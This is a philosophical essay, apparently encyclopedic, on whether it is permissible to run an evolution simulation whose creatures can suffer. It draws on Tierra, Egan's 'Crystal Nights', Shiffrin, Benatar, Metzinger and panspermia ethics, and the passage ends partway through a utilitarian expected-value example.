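# Is it permissible to run an evolution simulation whose creatures suffer?

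## The question and an example

An evolution simulation is a computer simulation in which entities reproduce with variation and under selection, so that new kinds arise without anyone designing each one. Researchers have run such simulations for decades, mostly to study evolution, and the entities in them are short programs that few people would think have feelings. Suppose someone had a fast enough computer to run a larger simulation for as long as it took creatures that can suffer to evolve. Would it be permissible to run it, and if so, on what terms? The question is for the creator, meaning whoever starts the simulation, controls it and can stop it.

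Similar questions appear in older works. In *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life*, Thiel, Bergmann and Grey trace a creature's complaint against its maker through the Book of Job, *Paradise Lost* and *Frankenstein*. They find in all three the idea that anyone who makes a world with sentient beings in it has a duty to avoid their suffering, or at least to keep it small. Those are different duties, and much of the disagreement about evolution simulations is about which one applies.

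### Tierra, step by step

Evolution needs replication, variation that offspring inherit, and differences in how well the variants reproduce, as *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* explains. Tierra, a pioneering system by the biologist Thomas Ray, has all three and uses surprisingly simple mechanisms. Ray (1991) describes it down to the individual instructions in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*.

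Ray wrote a self-replicating program of 80 machine instructions by hand and placed one copy in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, which he called the soup. The program locates the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, requests a free block of that length and copies itself there one instruction at a time. It then executes a "divide" instruction, which makes the copy a separate program with its own virtual processor. The first round takes 839 steps, and each later round takes 813.

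Mutation comes from random errors that Ray built in. Every instruction is five bits long, and the system flips about one bit somewhere in the soup for every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that a program copies. Instructions occasionally misfire too. For example, an instruction that should add one to a number may add two or nothing.

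The programs take turns on the real processor in small slices, and memory is finite. Once the soup is about 80 percent full, a routine that Ray named the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and errors in execution move a program up. A lineage therefore spreads if its members leave more copies before the reaper deletes them, without anyone scoring the programs. Filling the soup with about 375 programs takes some 400,000 instructions, which took two minutes on the laptop Ray used to develop the software.

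Then, typically within the first few million instructions, parasites appear. Ray traces one to a single flipped bit. The 42nd instruction of the ancestor is part of the marker for its copying routine, and the flip turns that marker into the one that means "end of program". The mutant measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring of that length, which lack the copying routine. They cannot reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs read and execute (though not overwrite) each other's code. A 45-instruction program that lies close enough to a complete one therefore runs its neighbour's copying routine and multiplies faster than the neighbour does. Ray had not designed the parasites or the forms that followed them: first programs resistant to the parasites, then hyper-parasites that divert a parasite's processor into copying them, then forms that could reproduce only in groups,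 and finally cheaters that invaded the groups.

Evolution simulations are a special case in ethics because their creator doesn't choose the creatures' traits directly. An engineer who builds a robot can leave pain out of the plans, but someone who runs an evolution simulation sets the conditions and gets whatever reproduces best under them, whether or not it feels pain.

The creator of a simulation can still steer its evolution. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. It gives a program extra processor time for completing a computing task that the researcher has chosen, such as adding two numbers, and programs that get this bonus copy themselves faster (*Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*). More recent systems do without some things that Ray had to supply. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective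 Intelligence* (2026) describes 2024 work in which self-replicating programs emerged from random code, with no hand-written ancestor and no explicit measure of fitness. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-replicating programs settled on strategies that did not destroy their neighbours, even when they had to solve tasks together to get energy.

Tierra's organisms are a long way from animals. Ray compared Tierra to the stage of self-replicating molecules that may have preceded cells, but he hoped to produce a digital parallel to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of multicellular forms that he dated to 600 million years ago. Anyone who thinks a creator should stop at single-celled life would want such a simulation stopped before it reached that point.

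### Creatures that can feel

The hypothetical case adds sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) divides this into two requirements. The being must have conscious states, and something further about those states must make them feel good or bad. Suffering is experience that feels bad, whether pain, fear, hunger or grief. Sentience is distinct from both intelligence and self-awareness. Thiel and colleagues illustrate the point with a toad, since one can object to tormenting a toad without supposing that it has any concept of itself.

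Sentience matters here because it is linked to moral status. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. If an entity has moral status, the philosopher Mary Anne Warren wrote, "we may not treat it in just any way we please" (quoted in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, 2025). Laboratories already make such a distinction. Thiel and colleagues observe that increasingly strict rules govern the treatment of mice in drug tests, while nobody worries about the welfare of bacteria in a microbiology experiment.

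Philosophers disagree about what gives a creature moral status. Peter Singer, following Jeremy Bentham, thinks it is the capacity to suffer or enjoy. Chalmers (2022), in *Reality+*, thinks any consciousness is enough. He imagines a being who perceives, thinks and pursues goals but never feels pleasure or pain. Killing it to save an hour on the way to work would be monstrous, he says, so moral status cannot depend on feeling good or bad. Both accounts give moral status to simulated creatures that suffer, because whatever suffers is also conscious. But if creatures became conscious before they could feel anything pleasant or unpleasant, a creator who accepts Chalmers's account would have to worry earlier than one who accepts Singer's. Chalmers thinks the ethical issues begin with minds. Cosmologists simulate galaxies without asking an ethics board, and he thinks a simulation of evolving plants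 raises little more concern.

### Starting, stopping and carrying on

Chalmers asks separately when one may create a simulation and when one may end it. These questions need to be divided further, because a creator can do four different things, and people often shift from arguing about one to arguing about another.

The creator can decline to start the simulation, in which case no creature exists who could suffer or complain. The creator can also start it and stop before sentience evolves. Stopping may delete something intricate, but if nothing in the run can feel, the deletion wrongs nobody inside it. This option differs from never starting mainly in risk, because the creator might stop too late.

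Once a simulation contains sentient creatures, its creator can let it continue or stop it. Letting it continue allows hunger and disease that the creator could prevent, even if it looks like doing nothing. Stopping it prevents that suffering but ends the lives of everyone in the simulation. Switching off a simulation is therefore routine before sentience emerges but may be mass killing afterwards. Someone can consistently hold that a simulation should never have been started and that its creator may not now end it.

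The border between the two kinds of stopping may be hard to see from outside. In *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?*, Merali describes how Anders Sandberg, who later wrote on the ethics of simulations at Oxford, deleted a small neural network from his computer in 1999 and felt slightly guilty about having killed something, though he very probably had not. Merali also asks him about a simulation built to compare health policies that accidentally develops inhabitants who can feel. Its programmers never decided to create anyone, but they must choose between intervening and shutting it down. Sandberg mentions one suggestion for easing their guilt, which is to move the inhabitants into a second, pleasant simulation afterwards.

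### Crystal Nights

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan dramatizes the dispute in his short story *Crystal Nights* (2008). A billionaire named Daniel Cliff acquires a small crystal that computes with light and is vastly faster than any other processor. He invites Julie Dehghani, whom he considers the best AI researcher of her generation, to dinner and offers her a job evolving conscious, human-level minds on the crystal.

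Julie immediately objects that evolution works through failure and death, and that an enormous number of sentient creatures lived and died on the way to human beings. Daniel says that part of her job would be to minimise the suffering, which shocks her more than if he had overlooked it. "What right do we have to inflict it at all?" she asks. He replies that she is surely grateful to exist, whatever her ancestors went through. She says she is, but nobody inflicted that suffering deliberately, and human beings could not have come about in any other way. Neither is true of Daniel's project. She thinks patient design could also produce minds, so she objects to his method, not to artificial minds as such.

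Daniel then argues that if he does not do it, someone with far worse intentions will. Julie asks how his project would stop the other person's, and he has no real answer beyond claiming that whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable. He adds that the creatures will be happy and grateful, because he can select for those traits, and Julie leaves in a taxi.

He goes ahead without her, working with an employee named Lucien Crace. Their world, Sapphire, is inhabited by Phites, crab-like creatures that can rearrange their own bodies. When one group learns to open up a living rival and copy its anatomy, Daniel selects both groups to inherit the planet, and ten million other Phites vanish instantly. He feels no guilt and considers these the most painless extinctions in history. In terms of the four acts, he has continued the run while ending most of the lives in it. He excuses this because he suspects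 that the Phites are no more conscious than ordinary crabs.

The doubt gets harder to sustain as the Phites develop. Within two years they make tools, build shelters and are at least as intelligent as chimpanzees, but they have no language. To force them to develop one, Lucien blights their crops and puts new food just beyond their reach. The method resembles Avida's bonus of processor time, except that Phites starve if they fail the task, and hundreds of millions of tribes do. Daniel considers altering the Phites so that hunger kills them faster, but Lucien points out that a quicker death would shorten the time they are motivated to innovate. Daniel drops the idea, giving up on minimising their suffering, and tells himself that what they feel is shallow.

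The Phites eventually learn to talk. Daniel finds an entry for grief in an index of their conversations, reads what they say about dead children, parents and friends, and orders, "No more death." The Phites become immortal. The crystal has room for only so many, so he also ends births, but couples keep trying to shape infants from material that no longer comes alive. Some Phites kill themselves. Software that Lucien calls the Thought Police keeps songs of mourning from spreading. There are no more great famines, but Daniel keeps food scarce enough to make the survivors work.

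Daniel draws the line at grief, which is late. By the definition of sentience above, the starving toolmakers were sentient if they could feel hunger as bad, and they didn't need a word for hunger to feel it that way. Daniel grants the Phites moral status at about the point when it becomes impossible to deny, and after the stage when granting it would have ended his project.

Later Daniel appears to a Phite whom his software names Primo, and explains who he is. Primo asks whether Daniel stopped the Phites having children, and whether he could have prevented the death of Primo's parents. Daniel could have prevented their deaths. He offers to revive the parents from stored records one day, when there is a bigger computer, but the generations further back are lost. Primo points out that Daniel could pause the simulation until that computer exists. Daniel refuses, because he needs the Phites to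 build it for him. Primo replies that Daniel came ill-prepared. He says their lives would have been less hard if Daniel had waited for the right machine, and that Daniel's grandchildren could have done the job if it could not be ready in his lifetime. Daniel says that a war is coming among his own people and that he needs allies, and he asks how Primo can refuse him when he gave him life.

Primo's complaint is narrower than Julie's. He does not say that he wishes he had never existed. A defender of such projects could accept his complaint in full and still run one later with better equipment.

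The Phites in effect refuse. Daniel gives them access to laboratory instruments in the outside world, expecting a new computer and his own immortality in return. They use the instruments to make a pocket universe and escape into it, taking the crystals with them. The release of energy burns Daniel over sixty percent of his body. Lucien resigns, saying he never believed in the war. In his hospital bed, Daniel dreams of a universe of his own and thinks that he will need workers in it.

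A story is not evidence about what evolved creatures would be like, and Egan has slanted this one against Daniel. Daniel is vain, his emergency is imaginary, and he breaks his promises whenever they become hard to keep. Condemning him does not mean condemning a creator who has a better purpose and keeps such promises, though that creator would still have to answer Julie's question.

### Stopping at single-celled life

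One answer is to run the simulation only while everything in it is single-celled, learn what you can from it, and then turn it off, because beyond that point some creatures may start to feel, and you would have caused any suffering they experienced.

Egan has come close to saying this in his own voice. In his earlier novel *Permutation City* (1994), according to his synopsis, a stranger offers Maria Deluca money to design the seed of an entire biosphere for the Autoverse, a virtual world with simple laws of physics. By the novel's second part, the Autoverse has produced the Lambertians, a sentient species resembling insects, according to EBSCO's *Permutation City by Greg Egan*. In *The Dust Theory*, a 2007 set of questions and answers about the book, Egan says he most regrets treating the idea of evolving intelligent life this way uncritically. He came to think that anyone who really did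 it would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would struggle and die between the first micro-organisms and intelligent life. He argues that we have no right to impose this on others just because our own ancestors went through it. He has no objection to genetic algorithms that breed programs for simple tasks.

He objects to the stretch of evolution between microbes and minds. A rule to stop at microbes follows fairly naturally from that objection, though he does not state it. Tomasik, who writes on the suffering of wild animals, is more tentative about a wider class of cases, including virtual worlds. He urges future people to ask whether creating new Darwinian ecosystems is acceptable, or whether they should pause and look for kinder alternatives.

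This position requires stopping the simulation before sentience arises, whenever that happens. "Single-celled" is a rough marker for that point. On Earth, single-celled organisms are far simpler than anything with a brain. But in a simulation the creator decides what a cell is, and a single program could in principle grow very complex without ever becoming many-celled.

The stopping view is that a creator should halt an evolution simulation before sentience emerges, for instance at single-celled life. The outweighing argument, which counts against this view, is that enough later happiness justifies the suffering that led to it. Daniel's remark about Julie being grateful to exist is a crude version. The conditional view permits a simulation with sentient creatures if its purpose is important, its suffering is unavoidable and its creatures are cared for. Daniel promised roughly this but did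 not deliver it. The replacement argument is that running the simulation is permissible because someone else would otherwise run it, perhaps more cruelly.

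## The case for stopping before anything can feel

The argument for the stopping view starts from a case in which a creator must decide whether to continue a simulation where all life is still single-celled.

1. If the simulation continues, it will foreseeably cause severe suffering.
2. The creatures who suffer cannot consent to it, and most of them gain nothing from it.
3. Stopping now harms no one, because no one exists in the simulation yet.
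4. So the creator should stop.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because someone could accept all three premises and still want to continue the simulation for the sake of the happy creatures who would also evolve. The argument also needs the claim that the prospect of happy lives does not justify imposing miserable ones on others. Philosophers have debated that claim mostly in connection with having children, and more recently with sending microbes to other planets.

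### The three premises

Premise 1 is a prediction based on Earth, the only place where anyone has seen what evolution does once animals appear. Most animals here die young, from hunger, disease, injury or predators. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a recent paper on terraforming and similar projects, treats this as the default expectation for any new biosphere. It adds that the suffering is probably a product of selection, which tends to favour pain because pain is so effective at steering animals away from whatever would kill them. O'Brien (2021) makes a similar prediction in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, arguing that evolution also favours scarcity and conflict, which tend to bring suffering.

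A creator could perhaps soften these pressures. But premise 1 requires only that there would be a great deal of severe suffering and that the creator can foresee it. It doesn't require that suffering would exceed happiness, which is much harder to show. Under nearly every moral theory, foreseeable severe suffering on that scale is a reason against continuing, though theories differ on how much other considerations can outweigh it.

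Premise 2 matters most to people who think morality depends partly on who is harmed and who benefits. Kantians, rights theorists and contractualists (who ask whether an act can be justified to each person it affects) all think this in some form. Classical utilitarians care about consent and distribution only where they change total welfare. The premise's numbers come from animals that lay many eggs. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula 2022) gives 200 to 6,000 eggs a season for a trout and 6,000 to 20,000 for a bullfrog, of which a handful reach adulthood. Many of the rest die before they can feel anything. Those that die slightly later may experience little besides hunger or a predator, and they don't benefit if their distant relatives eventually write music.

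Premise 3 is true on any theory, but theories disagree about whether it matters. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so nobody has a complaint if the simulation stops at the single-celled stage. Impersonal views such as total utilitarianism count an outcome with less happiness as worse even if nobody in it is worse off, so a total utilitarian will accept premise 3 but question whether it justifies stopping.

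### The procreation asymmetry

The missing claim is a version of the procreation asymmetry, the view that the prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to create it, while the prospect of a happy life is a weaker reason to create it, or no reason at all. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the second half by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Ordinary judgments about families support the asymmetry. A couple who know that any child they had would live briefly and in agony have a strong reason not to conceive, but a couple who know that their child would be happy do nothing wrong by staying childless, or at least do not wrong the child.

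The usual explanation of the asymmetry is that creating someone miserable leaves a person with a grievance, while declining to create someone happy does not. But if the bad things in a future life counted against creating it and the good things counted for nothing, it would be wrong to have a child who would have a splendid life and one toothache. Defenders of the asymmetry therefore usually let the good in a life make up for the bad in that same life, while denying that it gives anyone a separate reason to create the life. This version supports the case for stopping, because a later creature's happiness can make up for its own pain but not for the pain of a hatchling that starved a million generations earlier.

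Whether the asymmetry rules out creating the creatures can depend on how strong it is, as an invented example shows. Suppose that of 1,000 sentient creatures, 990 have short bad lives worth −1 each, and 10 have long good lives worth +200 each. The total is +1,010, so a total utilitarian would create them. On the strong asymmetry, the bad lives count against creating them and the good lives add no reason in favour, so they should not be created. A weak asymmetry that gives happy lives a quarter of their full weight also counts against creating them, since the sum is 500 − 990 = −490. At half weight the sum is 1,000 − 990 = +10, which favours creating them. Someone who holds only the weak form therefore has to know something about the numbers before siding with the stopping view, and nobody knows them for a simulation that doesn't exist.

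### Shiffrin on benefits nobody asked for

In 1999, the philosopher of law Seana Shiffrin offered a different argument that does not depend on adding lives together. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'* go through her argument step by step. They start with Jimmy, a boy with a painful and untreatable condition. He could not have been born without it, but his life is worth living on the whole. Most people say he cannot claim damages from the people responsible for his existence, since he is glad to be alive. The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared such cases to that of a drowning woman who can hardly sue her rescuer for breaking her arm while pulling her out of the water.

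Shiffrin thinks the comparison fails. The rescuer causes a small harm to prevent a much greater one, but Jimmy's parents harmed him while giving him a benefit. They did not save him from anything, because never being conceived harms nobody. She compares them instead to a man called Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune but can only do it by dropping gold bricks from a hot-air balloon. One brick breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. He keeps the gold and may well be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks he is still entitled to damages. In the same way, you may burn an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to keep his face from burning, but not to make his face extremely attractive.

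She explains this by denying that harm and benefit are opposite directions on one scale. On her account, harms are conditions, such as pain or death, that set a person's circumstances sharply against that person's will, while benefits are conditions such as pleasure or knowledge. Preventing a greater harm can justify causing a lesser one without consent, but conferring what she calls a pure benefit, one that does not consist in averting harm, generally cannot.

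Her principle applies even more strongly to an evolution simulation, because a creator who lets evolution continue is not rescuing anyone, and most of the creatures that are harmed never get the benefit. The principle also covers animals that can't consent. A vet may hurt a dog to spare it something worse, but it would be wrong to break the dog's leg in order to give it a wonderful holiday afterwards, and the dog's lack of consent isn't what makes it wrong.

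The balloon case may bother people because Wealthy might have killed someone. Another possible explanation is that the drowning woman would obviously agree to a broken arm, while it is less clear that Unlucky would agree to his injury. Shiffrin replies that the cases still differ when both people are equally likely to consent, though MIT OpenCourseWare questions this. Who is right makes little difference for the simulation, because a creature that will starve days after it begins to feel would not agree to this if it could understand what it was agreeing to.

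A bigger limitation is that Shiffrin argues for liability, not for a ban. She thinks all parents impose burdens on their children without consent and owe them something for it, and that this helps to justify compulsory child support. Parents can compensate their children because the children are there to receive it. In an evolution simulation, most of the creatures would be dead before anyone could compensate them. Even Daniel, with his stored records, can do nothing for the earliest Phites. Where compensation is impossible, the obvious alternative is not to cause the harm, but that goes beyond what Shiffrin argues.

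### The non-identity problem

The claim that a creator wrongs its creatures faces the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. McMahan's *Compensation for Wrongful Life* points out that a child conceived a month later would have come from a different egg and sperm, and so would have been a different child. If the first child has a hard life that is still worth living, it is difficult to say that conceiving it then made it worse off, because otherwise it would never have existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* notes that the problem affects a disturbingly large share of choices about the future, including many that don't look like choices about whom to create.

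Evolution simulations are an extreme case. In Tierra, a single flipped bit founded a lineage of parasites, so almost any change to the food supply or the mutation rate will eventually lead to an entirely different set of creatures. If Daniel had waited for a better machine, as Primo says he should have, Primo probably wouldn't have existed to have the easier life. Primo also proposes that Daniel pause the simulation until the bigger computer is ready, which avoids this problem because the same Phites would be there when it resumed.

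The non-identity problem does limited damage to the case for stopping. It defends a creator only against complaints on behalf of creatures whose lives are worth living. The case for stopping mainly concerns creatures whose lives are short and bad, and who have no reason to be glad they were created.

To object to creating creatures whose lives are hard but worth having, we need to explain how you can wrong someone without making them worse off. *Wrongful Life* describes a "birthright" argument, on which knowingly creating a child who cannot enjoy something that is the child's right violates that right, even though the child had no other way to exist. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, conclude that existence can rarely count as an injury on Feinberg's theory, and rely instead on a principle of parental responsibility. Philosophers still disagree about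 how high the standard should be. According to Brandt (2024), in *Procreative Obligations and the Directed Duty of Care*, some think a life worth living is enough, while others think parents owe a child a reasonable opportunity to thrive. An unsupervised evolution simulation would fail both standards for a large share of its creatures if they died as young as most animals do.

### Benatar's stronger claim

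People often confuse the stopping view with antinatalism, the position that it is nearly always wrong to bring anyone into existence. David Benatar defends antinatalism in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) with a much stronger asymmetry than the one above. He argues that if a person exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. If the person never exists, he says, the absence of pain is good even though nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is merely "not bad", because nobody is deprived of it.

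Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing because it avoids pain, while the missed pleasure is no loss to someone who was never there. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm if the life contains any pain, however happy it is otherwise. He supports this asymmetry between pain and pleasure by pointing out that it explains other common attitudes, such as why we are sorry for people who suffer in distant places but do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on uninhabited planets.

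Benatar's comparison is open to an obvious objection. If pleasure is good for those who have it, a life with a great deal of pleasure and one pinprick seems to have something that nonexistence lacks, and calling that lack "not bad" doesn't show that it is no worse than the pleasure. Most people reject Benatar's conclusion, and they can do so and still favor stopping. The case for stopping needs only the claim that you should not start a process that will make very large numbers of creatures suffer badly, for little or no gain to themselves, when stopping it deprives nobody. People who think it is good to have children could accept that, because it doesn't imply that a good life harms the one who lives it or that happiness gives no reason to create anyone. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* uses the same strategy against seeding planets and tries to rest its case on views that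 many different moral theories can share.

### Seeding other planets

Hardly anyone has worked out the ethics of evolution simulations in detail, but there is a small literature on directed panspermia, the seeding of lifeless planets with microbes in the hope that a biosphere will evolve. Tomasik connects the two topics. His list of future sources of suffering includes virtual wild animals, including those in large simulations that biologists might run to study evolution.

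O'Brien has two arguments against such missions. The first is that the people who launch them will never see the results, so the missions must serve some value other than human well-being. If sentient animals evolve, he argues, that value will probably be negative, because the features of natural selection that make suffering common on Earth would also operate on the target planet. The second is that, whatever the total balance of good and bad, creators have duties to their sentient creations, including a duty to give them a reasonable chance of flourishing, and nobody can fulfil these duties from light years away.

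The first argument applies to simulations about as well as to planets. O'Brien's second argument applies less well, because the creator of a simulation is not light years away and could in principle feed the hungry and treat the sick. It still applies to a creator who starts evolution and then abandons the creatures, or who, like Daniel, stays and uses hunger as a tool. It applies to an attentive creator only if the duties would be too heavy to meet in practice.

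Sivula takes the case for spreading life seriously. Earth will stay habitable for roughly 1 to 3.5 billion more years, while some red dwarf stars can shine for trillions. Life may be rare in the galaxy, and humanity may destroy itself before spreading it. If life is valuable in itself, he argues, there is at first sight a duty to seed other solar systems. He adds that someone unsure about the value of extra life still has reason to go ahead, because the usual views are that more life is better, better up to a point, or neutral, and none implies that life as such is bad.

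He then considers suffering. Seeding might be extremely good or a moral disaster, depending on facts about animal welfare that nobody has established, so he concludes that humanity should abstain until it knows more. Three years later, Sivula (2025), in *Essays in space ethics*, still finds compelling reasons to spread life but urges caution. Sandberg and Soryl (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, also call for a temporary moratorium, even though one of them leans towards valuing life for itself and the other towards counting only how living things feel. Sandberg explains this difference in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*.

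Little of the positive case for panspermia applies to a simulation. A simulated biosphere does not insure life against the end of the Earth, because it stops when somebody cuts the power. There is also no hurry. According to Centauri Dreams, Sandberg and Soryl calculate that cosmic expansion puts about a billion potentially habitable planets out of reach every year that people wait. In contrast, a creator can store a simulation halted at the single-celled stage indefinitely and resume it if someone later learns that continuing is safe. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* emphasizes this kind of flexibility, since a planet left alone can still be seeded later, while seeding could be nearly impossible to undo. If people who value life for itself are prepared to wait despite losing access to those planets, a creator who loses almost nothing by waiting has a weaker excuse for going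 on.

That paper also rejects the defence that nature contains more pleasure than suffering. It finds this standard too permissive, because creating someone exposes them to risks they cannot refuse, and too vague, because people disagree about how much pleasure would offset an agony such as burning alive in a wildfire. It also argues that nobody has shown that nature meets the standard. The paper is less helpful on whether benefits to humanity could justify the harm to the animals. It mostly sets those benefits aside and puts the burden of proof on anyone who appeals to them. The question matters a great deal for simulations because, although people seldom seed planets for research, research is the most likely reason to run an evolution simulation.

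### Metzinger's moratorium

The philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger has proposed a public policy close to the stopping view. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims at or knowingly risks producing "synthetic phenomenology", his term for conscious experience on artificial hardware. He also wants governments to fund research on consciousness and suffering alongside the ban, and the results could lead them to lift it early, narrow it or extend it.

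He argues that nobody can calculate the risk of what he calls an explosion of negative phenomenology, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no account of suffering that would apply to hardware other than brains. Since the outcome could be enormous and irreversible, he thinks it unethical to run the risk without being able to estimate it. He also thinks that the evolution of complex nervous systems on Earth was one such explosion, and he sees a danger of causing a second.

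These terms would ban a project meant to evolve sentient creatures. It seems they would also ban a project with some other purpose if its creator knew that sentience might emerge and carried on. They would not ban a simulation that reliably stopped at single-celled life, so the moratorium matches the stopping view fairly well, except that it would expire.

Metzinger openly gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness, and readers who don't share that priority will feel less bound by his conclusion. Someone could also answer his appeal to incalculable risk by saying that the chance of a vast amount of happiness is equally incalculable. To meet that objection, he needs the procreation asymmetry or something like it. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls his argument unsound as formulated and blames a category error that it considers common in discussions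 of AI. Anyone who is certain that no computer process could ever feel anything will reject premise 1 and see nothing wrong with running such a simulation, but Metzinger argues that nobody is entitled to that certainty yet.

He admits that the research needed to find out how artificial suffering arises might be what first produces it. An evolution simulation run to discover when sentience appears would be an example.

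### Does it also condemn having children?

A child does not consent to being born, will certainly suffer to some extent, and would not have been harmed by never being conceived. If these facts make it wrong to run a simulation, they seem to make it wrong to have children too.

The comparison with parents doesn't answer the argument, which also relies on the claim that most of those who suffer gain nothing. Parents normally expect their child's life to contain pleasure as well as suffering, and they expect to be around to help. A closer human parallel would be a couple who conceived a thousand children, knowing that all but ten would die soon after birth, and who planned to feed none of them. Nobody would defend that couple by pointing to how well the ten turned out. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (2024) suggests that people who create artificial life may owe it something like what a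 parent owes a child. If so, comparing creators with parents makes the usual evolution simulation look worse.

On this reply, the argument gives little reason to object to a simulation in which nearly every creature does well and the creator looks after each of them, since that would closely resemble parenthood. Defenders who rely on Shiffrin have more trouble with this comparison, because she thinks that even ordinary procreation imposes burdens without consent. Someone who is more confident that having children is innocent than that Unlucky deserves damages can reverse her argument and conclude that Unlucky does not deserve them.

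### Should Earth have stayed microbial?

Humans evolved through billions of years of hunger and early death. If a creator ought to stop at single-celled life, that may seem to imply that Earth would have been better off if life had stopped there too, which many people find absurd or even hateful.

In Egan's story, Julie gives the first half of the reply when she says that nobody inflicted that suffering deliberately. Whether the creator should continue is a question about what someone may do, and life on Earth had no creator (or none that the argument can assume), so there was no decision to criticise. The second half is that we can be glad of a result without approving of how it came about. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp may be deeply grateful that they met, but that gives her no reason to think anyone may set up refugee camps so that more couples can meet.

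Some defenders of stopping don't have to judge whether evolution on Earth was good. If the wrong lies in imposing harm without consent, then no one wronged the trilobites, and the question can stay open. Strict consequentialists can't leave it open, because they hold that an act is right or wrong only because of its outcomes. If they tell the creator to stop because the suffering would outweigh everything else, they must also say that it outweighed everything else in a similar history on Earth, whether or not anyone caused that history. Guy Kahane asks whether evolution was worth it, and a consequentialist who defends stopping may have to answer that it wasn't.

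A related objection is that anyone who thinks wild nature is too cruel to create must also want to destroy it. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* replies that it is wrong to conceive a child you intend to abandon, but it doesn't follow that you should kill orphans. Existing animals mostly try to stay alive, and killing them goes against that, while not creating them does not. The same distinction explains why the stopping view applies only before sentience emerges.

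### What an empty world leaves out

A creator who stops at microbes may prevent friendship, music and millions of years of contented lives. Under premise 3 this harms no one, but many people will find that irrelevant. Sivula argues that anyone who thinks future life adds no value must rate a future where life dies out after 6,000 years as highly as one where it lasts for 6 billion. He expects most people to find this hard to believe. He also describes the last person on Earth, who could save fragments of life with moderate effort and doesn't bother. She seems to do something wrong even though no human is left for her to harm.

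These examples count heavily against the strong form of the asymmetry. They count less against the weak form, which allows that happy lives are worth creating, but not regardless of the harm to others. In Sivula's examples, failing to preserve life spares no one any harm. If the last person could preserve life only by condemning many thousands of animals to starve for every one that flourished, it would be less clear that she should.

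A creator who stops also gives up less than it seems, because the simulation can be saved and resumed. Evolution may also not be the only way to get a world of happy artificial minds. Julie, for example, says she would rather design them. If such minds can come only from a long history of predation and famine, the defender of stopping has to say that we should go without them. Many people will disagree, particularly if the happy era that follows is long enough, and they can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion.

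### Why start at all?

The premises don't apply to a simulation in which nothing can feel, so they give no reason to avoid starting one. Ray learned a good deal about parasites and cooperation from Tierra, and if his programs felt nothing, his work did them no harm. A rule against all digital evolution would prevent people from learning from such simulations, even though they don't cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

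As Sandberg notes, microbes sent to a distant planet will not remain microbes. No one will be there to halt their evolution, so the only time to stop panspermia is before launch. The creator of a simulation can stop it later, but only if someone can tell when its creatures are close to being able to feel, and evolution on a fast computer might pass that point within days. Building a limit into the simulation is safer than relying on someone to watch it. Tierra's soup, for example, had a fixed size, which restricts how complex anything in it can become, and a creator can set a similar limit before the simulation starts.

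The creator also has to be willing to stop when the time comes. Daniel began with a promise to minimise suffering and dropped it as soon as it slowed his progress. By the time a simulation gets interesting, its creator has spent money on it and probably boasted about it, and the evidence that anything in it can feel will be open to dispute for a long time. A saved copy raises the same worry, because the next person to open it may have fewer scruples. Creators who can't ensure that they and anyone who inherits the files will stop in time have a good reason not to run the simulation at all.

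## The case that later happiness outweighs the suffering

Total utilitarians judge an act by all the happiness that results minus all the suffering, no matter who feels it or when. On this view, stopping the simulation at single-celled life could be a serious mistake. If it would have led to billions of people living well for millions of years, stopping it prevents all that happiness. The hunger and early death of the animal stage would have been necessary for that civilisation to evolve.

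Later happiness might also outweigh the suffering of evolution more easily in a simulated civilisation than in ours. The simulated civilisation's members don't have to die when their star burns out, and once they exist, the creator can feed them and cure their diseases.

The argument assumes that there is no gentler way to get the same result. A total utilitarian wants the best option available, not just one that does more good than harm. If the creator could use the same computer to design happy minds directly, a total utilitarian would tell them to do that instead of simulating evolution.

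### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the animal stage contains 500 units of happiness and 1,500 of suffering, and the civilisation that may follow contains 3,500 of happiness and 500 of suffering. These figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones for Earth, let alone for a simulation.

The animal stage adds up to −1,000 and the civilisation to +3,000. If p is the probability that the civilisation arises, the expected value of the simulation is

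−1,000 + 3,000p

The expected value is positive when p is greater than one third. At p = 1/2 it is +500, so a total utilitarian with no better use for the computer would run the simulation, even though half of such simulations would produce the animals' suffering and no civilisation.

If suffering counts double, the animal stage is worth 500 − 3,000 = −2,500 and the civilisation 3,500 − 1,000 = +2,500, so the simulation breaks even only if the civilisation is certain to arise (p = 1). Two people who agree on every fact about the simulation can therefore disagree about whether to run it because one of them gives suffering twice the weight.

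A defender of the simulation could reply that the civilisation in this example is far too small. The creator could save the simulation when the civilisation begins and run ten copies from there, each with different random events, without repeating the animal stage. The simulation then has positive expected value if p is above 1/30 with equal weights, above 1/10 with double weight on suffering, and above 1/5 with triple weight. But copying stops helping at a weight of seven, because the 500 units of suffering in each copy then cancel its 3,500 units of happiness.

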